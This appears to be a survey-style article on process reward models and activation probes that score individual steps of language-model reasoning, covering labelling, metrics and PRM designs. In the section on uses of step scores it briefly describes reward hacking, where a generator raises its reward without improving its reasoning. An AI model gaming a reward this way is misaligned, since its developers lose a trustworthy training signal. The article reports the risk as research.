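# Process reward models and activation-based methods as judges of reasoning steps

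## What a reasoning step is and who can judge it

Process reward models and activation probes automatically judge the reasoning that large language models write when they solve a problem. Language models do better on hard questions if they write some working before the answer. The working from one attempt at a problem is a reasoning trace, and the model that wrote it is the generator. A step is a segment of the trace, usually a line or a paragraph, that receives its own score. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate trained model that reads the problem and the trace so far and scores each step. A probe is a small classifier that works from the numbers the generator computes internally. Both differ from an outcome reward model, which gives one score to a whole solution. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where people can check the steps.

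### A trace and its faults

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, assembled 3,400 machine-written solutions to mathematics problems, with the first error in each marked by experts. One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, began roughly like this:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
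3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The third step is false. The symmetry of cosine about 180° gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which leads to n = 152, so the model's final answer was wrong. The fourth step is a true statement about cosines but does not fix the solution, so whether it is a good step depends on how "good" is defined.

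The boundaries between steps are a convention. Models often leave a blank line between steps, but some do it after every short sentence and others hardly at all. Zheng and colleagues had a second model reinsert the breaks at more regular places. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used much longer traces and merged neighbouring blocks until every step held at least 400 tokens (words or fragments of words).

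A solution can reach the correct final answer and still contain faulty steps. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a reasoning error. One correctly said that a violin's resonance frequency goes down when a mute sits on the bridge, but supported this with an argument about amplitude. Most of the 24 errors were milder. Eight were in a side branch or were repaired later in the trace, seven were in supplementary claims, and seven were calculation slips that happened not to change the conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer.

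Older and weaker models did worse on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of solutions with correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. The physics figure from Yeadon and colleagues is not directly comparable, because the problems differ and the *ProcessBench* annotators, unlike Yeadon and colleagues, also counted missing justifications as errors. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, used a simple arithmetic check and found slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of the correct answers from five leading models. That check cannot detect when a model misstates a physical rule and then computes the right number.

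A wrong answer shows that there is an error but not where it is. Subhnil and colleagues distinguish three situations that end in the same wrong answer. In the first, the problem is beyond the generator's ability. In the second, the trace stays recoverable to the end, so another attempt could succeed. In the third, one step makes a recoverable trace unrecoverable. They distinguished these using rollouts, which are fresh continuations sampled from a partial trace. For two Qwen3 models, the first situation was the most common, and fewer than half of the wrong traces were recoverable at the outset. Only the third situation has a decisive step to find, although traces in the other two may well contain false steps.

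Even careful readers disagree about where an error is. Yeadon and colleagues labelled their traces in two independent ways, using physicists and a debate between two language models. The two methods agreed in 79.3% of cases on whether a trace contained an error. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for a uniform guess. On the same data, a rule that ignores the reasoning and flags a trace exactly when its answer differs from the reference answer reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.888 (the average of the share of faulty traces flagged and the share of clean ones passed). However, it misses all 24 faulty traces with correct answers and does not identify the faulty step in any trace.

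### Activations, and what reads them

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers, at that token. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model used in several experiments on step judging, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it produces about 131,000 numbers per token. Each vector depends only on its own token and earlier tokens. The language-modelling head turns the last layer's vector into a probability for every possible next token. A head is a small module that converts a vector from a larger network into some output.

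A PRM that outputs a number judges a step from activations, as an activation-based method does, but the activations come from a different model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe a typical construction in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They took a language model already tuned for mathematics and replaced its language-modelling head with a head of two linear layers that outputs a single number. They then trained the result on steps with known labels, reading the score at the last token of each step.

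Write x for the problem and r₁…rₜ for the steps so far. Let h with a subscript stand for the activations that a given set of weights produces on that text. Then, in the simplest case,

PRM score of step t = g( h_φ(x, r₁…rₜ) )

probe score of step t = g′( h_θ(x, r₁…rₜ) )

where θ are the generator's weights, φ the weights of the separate model after training, and g and g′ the two heads.

| | Scoring PRM | Probe |
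|---|---|---|
| Whose activations the head reads | A separate model's | The generator's own |
| Whether judge training changes the model beneath | Usually yes, along with the head | No, the generator stays frozen |
| Whether a model reads the text again | Yes, the separate model does | No, if the system keeps the activations from writing |

The PRM's activation vector and the generator's are both functions of the same tokens. Anyone with the generator's weights can run it over a finished trace and recover its activations, up to rounding error. A probe therefore has no information about the generator's thinking beyond what the text and weights together determine. The two vectors are different functions of the text, however, because fine-tuning shapes the PRM's activations for judging, while the generator's are shaped for writing. The probe can use only whatever information about correctness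 the generator's activations carry.

A model's activations carry some information about whether its solution is correct. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations over each solution to a set of competition problems and fitted a linear classifier to the averages. The classifier distinguished right solutions from wrong ones with about 80% accuracy at every layer, on a dataset where the model gets a little under half the problems right. This result applies to whole solutions, not individual steps, and it is unclear whether the classifier detected the quality of the reasoning or something cruder, such as the difficulty of the problem.

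A PRM can score text from any source, including a closed model or a student. A probe needs access to the generator's internals, and it must be retrained for each generator because different models' vectors encode things differently. However, adding a probe takes far fewer computing resources. The judge that Guo and colleagues built for Llama 3.1 8B has about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models they compared it with have between 6.7 and 13 billion.

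Not every judge fits the scheme neatly. *Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) uses a small transformer of 9.8 million parameters that reads the frozen generator's attention weights and next-token scores instead of its hidden vectors. It still belongs with the probes because it uses the generator's own computation without changing the generator. The equations above do not describe PRMs that write a critique before giving a verdict. Another approach builds an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influenced which others, and classifies the step from the graph's shape.

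### Measuring a judge

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 steps, from a hundred solutions of ten steps each, and 50 of the steps (5%) are wrong. At some cut-off the judge flags 90% of the wrong steps, which makes 45. It also flags 10% of the 950 sound ones, which makes 95. Of its 140 flags, 45 are right, or about 32%. The 90% is the judge's recall, the 10% its false-positive rate and the 32% its precision. In general, for a share p of wrong steps,

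precision = p × recall / ( p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate )

The share of wrong steps therefore matters a great deal, and it varies widely between datasets. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) reports the shares for traces by Llama 3.1 8B, and Ni and colleagues report those for traces by the newer Qwen3-8B. The last column is calculated by assuming a judge with the same 90% recall and 10% false-alarm rate throughout.

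| Steps | Share wrong | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.2% | 2% |
| Arithmetic expressions (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.2% | 10% |
| The example above | 5% | 32% |
| GSM8K word problems (Zhao and colleagues) | 6.6% | 39% |
| MATH competition problems (Ni and colleagues) | 17.3% | 65% |
| Meeting planning (Ni and colleagues) | 58.8% | 93% |

These shares depend partly on how the steps were labelled. Zhao and colleagues discarded every step after the first error. For the two synthetic sets, they also kept only steps on which two labelling methods agreed, which they say made wrong steps even rarer.

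Recall and the false-positive rate both change with the cut-off. AUROC summarises performance across all cut-offs as the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that the judge ranks a random wrong step as worse than a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how common wrong steps are, because recall is calculated only from wrong steps and the false-positive rate only from sound ones. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, does depend on how common wrong steps are. Guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of wrong steps, which is 0.05 in the example.

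AUROC and PR-AUC can give very different impressions of the same judge. On arithmetic expressions, the graph-based method of Zhao and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.925 but a PR-AUC of 0.289, which is still about 24 times what guessing would score. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the method must also flag 37% of the sound ones. Because only 1.2% of steps are wrong, only about 3% of the flagged steps would actually be wrong. PR-AUC can also mislead when compared across datasets, because the score from guessing varies. One version of the judge by Ni and colleagues scores 0.740 on trip planning, where guessing would score 0.524, and 0.616 on GSM8K, where guessing would score 0.061. The GSM8K result is more impressive, even though the score is lower.

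Best-of-N uses the judge to choose among whole solutions. Suppose ten of the hundred solutions in the example answer the same problem. Best-of-N combines each solution's ten step scores into one number, often the lowest score or the product, and selects the solution with the highest number. It succeeds if that solution's final answer is correct. A judge can be useful here even if its flags are poor. If it falsely flags 10% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, a sound ten-step solution has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of receiving no flags. Rejecting every flagged solution would discard about two-thirds of the sound ones, but the highest-scoring solution of the ten could still be good.

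A good best-of-N result is weak evidence that a PRM can find errors. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same base model on different kinds of labels and tested them on both tasks. When picking the best of eight solutions, the PRM trained on rollout labels averaged 65.9% correct answers over seven benchmarks, and the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%. (A majority vote got 66.2%, and at least one of the eight solutions was right 74.7% of the time.) On *ProcessBench*, where the task is to identify the first faulty step or report that there is none, the human-labelled PRM scored 56.5 and the rollout-labelled one 40.1, on a 100-point scale that balances accuracy on faulty and error-free solutions. Best-of-N checks only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize a PRM for accepting a flawed solution that reaches the right answer.

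### What a step score is for

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides the uses of step scores into two groups, which are guiding extra computation when a model answers and reinforcement learning. The first group includes selecting among finished solutions, as in best-of-N, which needs only a good ranking within one problem. A judge that only recognised hard problems could achieve a respectable AUROC on steps from many problems without helping to choose between two answers to the same one.

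Guiding a search is harder for a judge because it has to score a partial trace before anyone knows how it ends, and an early mistake eliminates the better branch. Ni and colleagues had Qwen3-8B propose five candidates for each step and kept only the one that the judge scored highest. Accuracy on MATH was between 70% and 76% for every judge they tried, below the 92.4% that the model reached with a single ordinary attempt. They sampled the candidates at a higher temperature (with more randomness), which may account for much of the drop, so the result doesn't cleanly measure the quality of the judges. It does show that choosing step by step doesn't always improve accuracy. Speed also matters in a search, because the judge runs at every step.

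In training, the score serves as a reward, and the generator is updated to increase it. Step scores are attractive because a reward for the final answer alone does not show which step caused success or failure, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The danger is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the reasoning does not improve. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that PRMs, as learned models, can be biased, miscalibrated or hacked. A probe has an additional problem because it was trained on the generator's earlier activations, and training the generator changes them.

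A developer diagnosing why a model fails, or a person checking a proof, needs to find the first fault, which a ranking of whole solutions doesn't identify. Precision matters most for this use because somebody has to read each flag. The amount of computation matters less. Zhao and colleagues present their graph method as a tool for debugging a model to which the developer has full access, and concede that it takes too much computation for everyday verification.

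## Deciding what counts as a good step, and labelling it

Anyone who trains or tests a step judge needs labelled steps, and the labels depend on what "good" means. Researchers use "step quality" for at least four properties, and a step can score well on one and badly on another.

### Four targets

A step is locally valid if it is correct given the problem and the steps before it. A teacher checks for this when marking a proof line by line. Whether a step is locally valid does not depend on who or what writes the next one.

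Continuation value is the probability that the generator ends with a correct answer if it carries on from a given point. Write sₜ for the problem together with the first t steps, and let Y equal 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Vₜ = P( Y = 1 | sₜ )

Nobody can observe this probability directly, so researchers sample K rollouts from sₜ and take the share that succeed:

p̂ₜ = ( Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_K ) / K

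Continuation value depends on the model as well as the text. From the same half-finished solution, a strong model might reach the right answer nine times out of ten and a weak one hardly ever. The value at step 0, before any reasoning, measures how hard the problem is for that model. Zhang and colleagues stress that continuation value differs from what a PRM is supposed to predict. A PRM should predict whether a step is correct, which is already settled once the step is written, while continuation value forecasts whether the model will go on to reach the right answer.

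Progress is the change in continuation value that a step brings, Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁. Suppose a search is choosing between two partial solutions. The latest step in the first lowered its value from 0.75 to 0.6, and the latest step in the second raised its value from 0.3 to 0.5. Ranking by value favours the first solution, while ranking by progress favours the second. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that rewards for search and reinforcement learning should measure progress, because this better balances exploring new routes with exploiting promising ones. It also recommends measuring progress with rollouts from a different model than the one being trained.

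A step's influence is how much the final answer would change if the step were different or missing. Influence is separate from correctness, since a false step can determine the answer and a true one can have no effect on it. Researchers measure influence by editing the written reasoning or by tracing the generator's internal computation.

### A worked trace

Take the problem of finding the sum of all integers x for which x² − 2x − 15 < 0. The roots are −3 and 5, so the integers run from −2 to 4 and the answer is 7. Suppose a weak generator writes this:

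1. The parabola opens upward, so the inequality holds strictly between the two roots.
2. To find the roots, factorise x² − 2x − 15.
3. The factors are (x + 5)(x − 3), so the roots are −5 and 3.
4. Multiplying out gives +2x, which has the wrong sign. The factors must be (x − 5)(x + 3), so the roots are −3 and 5.
5. The integers from −3 to 5 add up to 9, so the answer is 9.

Suppose also that eight rollouts from each point give the following (invented) results.

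| Step | Successes out of 8 | Success rate | Progress | Highest rate now or later | Locally valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (problem only) | 6 | 0.75 | – | 0.75 | – |
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.625 | no |
| 4 | 5 | 0.625 | +0.25 | 0.625 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.625 | 0 | no |

Step 3 contains a sign error and is the first invalid step. The generator corrects the error at step 4. The trace fails because step 5 includes the two end points, which step 1 had ruled out.

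Subhnil and colleagues define the step at which recovery is lost in a way that allows for such repairs. They take the highest continuation value at the current step or any later one,

V*ₜ = max { Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, …, V_T }

where T is the last step, and look for the first t at which V*ₜ is at or below 0.1. In the example this is step 5. The dip at step 3 does not count, because the value rises again afterwards. The definition relies on hindsight, so a judge that has read only the first three steps may have no way of knowing whether a repair will follow.

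Progress also identifies step 5 as the most harmful step, and it credits step 4, even though step 4's value of 0.625 is still lower than the trace's starting value. The text suggests that step 3 had almost no influence on the final answer, because step 4 replaced its roots. Steps 4 and 5 together produced the 9, and one of those two steps is correct.

### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of solutions that a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote for MATH problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. A step is neutral if it is appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. It is positive if it also moves the solution forward. All other steps are negative. The labels therefore reflect both whether a step is locally valid and whether the labeller thought it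 made progress.

The cost of labelling influenced what the labellers were shown. In a small first phase, they judged several alternative next steps at each point and spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, they were given whole solutions and stopped at the first step they labelled negative. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM rated highly, because they expected labels on these to improve it most. Only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions reached the correct answer, although 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

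The labellers saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem. To qualify, each had to match Lightman and colleagues' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions, which still allows a good deal of disagreement. The researchers kept mixing test questions into the later work and removed labellers whose work got worse.

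For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues put more effort into each solution by having three annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics look for the first error. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which three annotators never agreed, about 30% of the total. Among the remaining solutions, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions, but on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones. The annotators were so hesitant on olympiad problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had withheld from their own annotators.

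Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more trustworthy. It also removes many of the solutions in which the location of the first error is debatable, so a judge's accuracy on *ProcessBench* is probably higher than it would be on an unfiltered sample.

### Labels from rollouts

Rollouts can label steps without a human reader. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is the same as continuation value. A model called the completer finishes the solution eight times from each step. A hard label marks the step as good if any of the eight attempts reaches the correct answer, and a soft label is the fraction of attempts that do. The method needs only the known answer to each problem, and Wang and colleagues used it to label around 440,000 solutions.

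On the worked trace, the hard labels for the five steps are good, good, good, good and bad. The third step is false but is labelled good because three rollouts recovered from it. The soft labels hint at a problem there, but they also give the two sound steps before it only 0.75.

At eight rollouts per step, a 16-step solution takes 128 rollouts. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced this number with OmegaPRM, which uses binary search. It starts with rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and if all fail, it moves to the first half. For M steps and k rollouts at each tested point, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM, so 16 steps need about 32. On the worked trace, a search that starts at step 3 reaches step 5 after two batches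 of rollouts. Luo and colleagues also stored the rollouts in a tree, so that a wrong one could become the starting point for another search. They collected over 1.5 million labels.

The binary search assumes that rollouts give no false positives or negatives. In practice a small number of rollouts often misleads. If the true continuation value is V, all K rollouts fail with probability (1 − V)ᴷ:

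| True continuation value | All 4 fail | All 8 fail | All 16 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

A sound step in a hard problem may well have a true value of 0.1, meaning that a rollout from it has a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer. With eight rollouts, there is a 43% chance that all of them fail and the step is wrongly labelled as bad. In a binary search, one such mistake sends the rest of the search into the wrong half of the solution.

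Sampling more rollouts makes this error rarer, but makes it more common for a false step to be labelled good. Suppose a step is false, but the completer still reaches the right answer one time in ten, by noticing the mistake or by making a second one that cancels it. The chance that the step's hard label is "good" is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw something like this when they checked their labels against 160 steps from GSM8K they had annotated by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four rollouts and became less accurate as rollouts were added, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. However, the PRMs they trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

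Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels, and that a completer gave markedly worse labels when its training data left out the questions in the sample. Rollout labels are therefore likely to be worst on new and difficult problems.

Progress is harder to estimate than value because it is a difference between two noisy numbers. In the worked trace, the rates at steps 3 and 4 each have a standard error of about 0.17, and their difference has a standard error of about 0.24, so the gain of 0.25 at step 4 could easily be chance. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) nevertheless used a progress-based rule with some success, on traces in which a model writes tests for software. The rule labels most steps by comparing their rollout score with that of the preceding text. When people reviewed 450 of the labels, they changed 46, or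 about 10%, though correcting existing labels usually turns up fewer disagreements than labelling from scratch.

Finding where a trace stops being recoverable requires rollouts from many points in it. Subhnil and colleagues sampled at steps 0, 1 and 2 and at every second step after that, usually with eight rollouts and sometimes with sixteen. Under their threshold of 0.1, a trace counts as recoverable if one rollout in eight succeeds (0.125), but not if only one in sixteen does. The definition is somewhat robust to noise, because an unlucky run of failures in the middle of a trace has no effect if rollouts from a later point do better. An earlier rule, which chose the first step with the lowest estimated value, rarely picked the same step. Moving the threshold between 0.05 and 0.10 changed the share of each type of failure by less than two percentage points.

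### Labels from a language model

A language model can also read the solution and mark each step, as a human annotator would. This produces labels for local validity with a single reading instead of many rollouts. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych gave the judge a reference solution and had it match each step to the relevant lines before labelling it. On MATH problems, this used an average of 4,591 tokens per solution, compared with 10,569 for rollouts.

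Rizvi and colleagues compared labels from the judge and from rollouts with human labels on 56 MATH solutions and 30 from GSM8K. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 76.2% for the judge and 76.4% for rollouts on MATH, and 87.5% and 87.3% on GSM8K. But among steps that corresponded to a single line of the reference, rollouts caught 85% of the wrong ones, compared with 70% for the judge, and passed only 67% of the right ones, compared with 84%. The rollouts came from an 8-billion-parameter model, and one would expect them to reject many correct steps if the model often fails from a good position.

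Judges are less reliable when the criterion is vague. *PRO-Step* (2026) used the model QwQ-32B to label steps in traces where a system searches for documents and then answers a question. Human reviewers agreed with 84% of its step labels on 50 traces. A separate audit by a frontier model measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for search steps and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. To label the intermediate reasoning steps, the labeller had to decide whether a passage offered new useful information, which is closer to progress or influence than to validity. These steps made up only 10% of the audit, so 0.12 is a rough estimate.

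Zhang and colleagues compared the labelling methods by training a PRM on each. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions with rollouts and with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. On *ProcessBench*, the rollout-labelled PRM scored 40.1 and the judge-labelled one scored 46.5. A PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, with fewer than a third as many solutions. The rollout-labelled PRM accepted only 54% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, while the judge-labelled one accepted 95%. This fits the idea that rollout labelling marks sound steps as wrong when the problem is hard for the completer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real step annotations, did very badly on *ProcessBench*.

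The two automatic methods make different mistakes, so a label is more likely to be correct when they agree. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset clearly outperformed one trained on all the rollout labels and roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels.

Hard and soft rollout labels gave similar results on unfiltered data, perhaps because the noise hid any difference, but hard labels were substantially better on filtered data. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one of the eight rollouts to succeed before calling a step good. Performance fell as they required more successes, so they recommend marking a step as bad only when every rollout fails.

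The filter can discard correctly labelled solutions. In the worked trace, rollouts place the error at step 5, but a judge looking for the first false statement would place it at step 3, so the solution would be thrown away. Both labels are correct, because the two methods define the error differently. The filtered data used to train a PRM would therefore contain few traces in which the generator makes a mistake and repairs it.

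### Traces that revise themselves

PRM800K and *ProcessBench* both label steps only up to the first error. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but not help solve the problem, and Zheng and colleagues considered the correctness of such steps too debatable to label. Stopping at the first error loses little information when solutions are short and never revisit earlier steps. The *ProcessBench* solutions average between five and nine steps, depending on the subset.

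Newer reasoning models write much longer traces, in which they try an approach, check it, abandon it and start again. This backtracking doesn't always involve an error. In one solution that Lightman and colleagues reproduce, the generator must find an odd number, gets 4, states that 4 is not odd and goes on to find 17. Every line is true, so there is no error to mark. Labelling is harder when the generator states something false and later retracts it, as in step 3 of the worked trace. The first error is then real, but it may have nothing to do with why the trace failed. If the trace ends correctly, the error may not matter at all, as with the errors in side branches or repaired later that Yeadon and colleagues found in physics solutions.

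Local validity is even harder to judge when steps are longer. Subhnil and colleagues use steps of 400 tokens or more, which can contain both a mistake and its correction. Whether such a step is locally valid depends on whether the annotator judges everything in it or only its conclusion.

Most other benchmarks also target the first error. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), BIG-Bench Mistake marks the first logical error in solutions to reasoning puzzles, and the task in several mathematics benchmarks is to find the first faulty step. PRMBench instead labels every step with specific types of error, grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. A language model inserts the errors and people verify them. This makes the location of each error much less debatable, but inserted errors may not resemble those that models make and then correct on their own.

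For their long traces, Subhnil and colleagues labelled the point where recovery is lost instead of the first error. That label is more useful to a system that must decide when to abandon an attempt and restart, since stopping the worked trace at step 3 would have discarded a solution that still had a good chance of success. Someone checking a proof needs to know whether each step is locally valid and whether a later step withdrew the false claim. Neither a first-error label nor a continuation value contains that information.

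## Scoring steps with a process reward model

Developers usually build a PRM from a language model that is already good at the subject, since checking a step takes much of the same knowledge as writing one. They mark where each step ends and train the model to predict the step's label at that point. To give a whole solution a single score, they also choose a rule for combining the step scores.

### Training the classifier

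Most PRMs treat a blank line as the end of a step. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead began each solution with "Step 1:" and let the generator number its own steps, to avoid very short ones. Because the PRM's output at a step boundary depends only on the text so far, one pass scores every step.

Let rₜ be 1 if step t has a "good" label and 0 if it has a "bad" one. Let pₜ be the probability of "good" that the model outputs at the end of the step. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled steps:

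L = −[ rₜ log pₜ + (1 − rₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ]

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the step is good and 2.30 if it is bad, so training penalises confident mistakes most. With soft labels, rₜ is the fraction of rollouts that succeed.

The probability can come from a new head, as in the PRM by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues described earlier, or from the model's existing vocabulary. In the second case, the model learns to output one of two tokens, such as "Yes" or "No", and the score is the probability of the positive token. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way to judge medical reasoning, using "+" and "−" as the two tokens.

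Flagging errors also requires a cut-off score. Zheng, Wang and colleagues set it at 0.5. For PRMs whose scores have no natural cut-off, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, picked the value that worked best on 40 labelled solutions from each subject. This helps those PRMs, but a user in a new subject might not have labelled solutions for choosing a cut-off.

The approach grew out of work on grade-school word problems. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers. Both led to similar final-answer accuracy, but correct reasoning required step feedback or a reward model that imitated it.

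Lightman and colleagues then applied step feedback to the harder MATH problems. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on PRM800K to predict each step's label at the step's last token, and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked one with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different data, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of step labels.

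### PRMs that write before they score

A classifier has to reach its verdict within a single pass. A generative PRM first writes out its reasoning about the step. GenPRM writes an analysis of each step and then a short Python program to check it. It receives the program's output and answers Yes or No. The score is

r̂ₜ = P( Yes | problem, steps 1…t, analyses and program outputs so far )

Because the model samples its analysis, a second run can give a different score. Averaging over several runs usually makes the verdict more accurate.

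Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained GenPRM on 23,000 examples built from MATH problems. A model trained on the same labels to immediately answer Yes or No scored 60.0 on *ProcessBench*. The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 with one run and 80.5 with eight. Most of the gain came from the written analysis. With eight runs, GenPRM scored 79.3 when it wrote the analysis but stopped before the code, and 66.5 when it ran the code without writing an analysis.

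*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ThinkPRM, a reasoning model fine-tuned to write a long check of the solution. ThinkPRM outperformed classifiers on several benchmarks using only 1% of the PRM800K labels for training. A model that can already reason about mathematics presumably needs few examples to learn how to format a verdict.

A judge can also use the steps that come after the one it is judging. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave a generative PRM these later steps along with its own earlier verdicts. Removing the later steps lowered the *ProcessBench* score of the 4-billion-parameter model from 72.3 to 56.3. Later steps can reveal that an odd-looking step was a useful detour. They also contain the final answer, which may simply show a judge that can solve the problem itself whether the solution is wrong.

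All this writing takes many tokens. GPRM used about 19,000 per problem to judge a single solution and about 163,000 to choose among eight. During a search, the later steps don't exist yet, so the system has to complete every candidate before GPRM can score it. This raised token use by 72%, to about 262,000 per problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that sampling more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better than running GenPRM unless the token budget was larger.

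### Step rewards from outcome labels

An implicit PRM needs no step labels at all. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. It starts with two copies of a language model, one of which stays frozen as a reference. The other is the reward model, and it trains on whole solutions labelled right or wrong. The reward for a solution y to a problem x is

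R(y) = β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give the text, and β is a positive constant. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens. The reward for step t is the part of the sum that comes from its own tokens:

rₜ = β Σ log( π_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ), summed over the tokens i in step t

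Suppose a step has three tokens, and the trained model assigns them 1.2, 0.5 and 0.9 times the probability that the reference model does. The product of these ratios is 0.54, so with β = 0.05, the reward is 0.05 × log 0.54, or about −0.03. The reward is negative because training on right and wrong answers made this step less likely overall.

The running total of these rewards estimates how well the solution will turn out, so each step's reward is the change in that estimate, which is similar to progress. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) applies a similar idea to outcome reward models, scoring a step by how much the model's output changes from the start of the step to the end. PRIME, a method covered in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), uses implicit rewards in reinforcement learning and keeps updating the reward model on the generator's new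 solutions.

Implicit PRMs have been poor at finding errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues report that two versions of EurusPRM, an implicit PRM, each scored about 31 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 56.5 for a classifier trained on PRM800K. An outcome label shows that a solution failed but not which step was wrong, so the model has to learn to locate errors from many examples.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a PRM without step labels or known answers by distilling a language model's ability to judge steps. The PRM scored 8 to 14 points higher than a prompted language model across the *ProcessBench* subsets.

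| Design | Labels needed for training | Work needed to score a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One for every step | One pass through one model |
| Generative PRM | Fewer step labels, with written analyses | Often thousands of generated tokens, times the number of runs |
| Implicit PRM | One for every solution | One pass through each of two models |

### Combining the step scores

Best-of-N needs one number for each solution. Suppose trace A has four steps that score 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97, and trace B has ten steps that all score 0.93.

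| Rule | Trace A | Trace B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.93 | B |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.48 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.78 | 0.93 | B |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.93 | A |

If the scores are accurate probabilities and errors are independent, the product is the probability that every step is sound. The minimum rates a solution by its worst step. The last-step score makes sense for a PRM that predicts continuation value, because the final value should already reflect the effect of earlier errors. But if the PRM scores local validity, the last-step score ignores the probable error in A's third step.

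*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product of the step scores for PRMs trained as binary classifiers and the minimum for those with real-valued outputs, including implicit PRMs. Multiplying implicit rewards would make little sense, since two negative scores would give a positive product.

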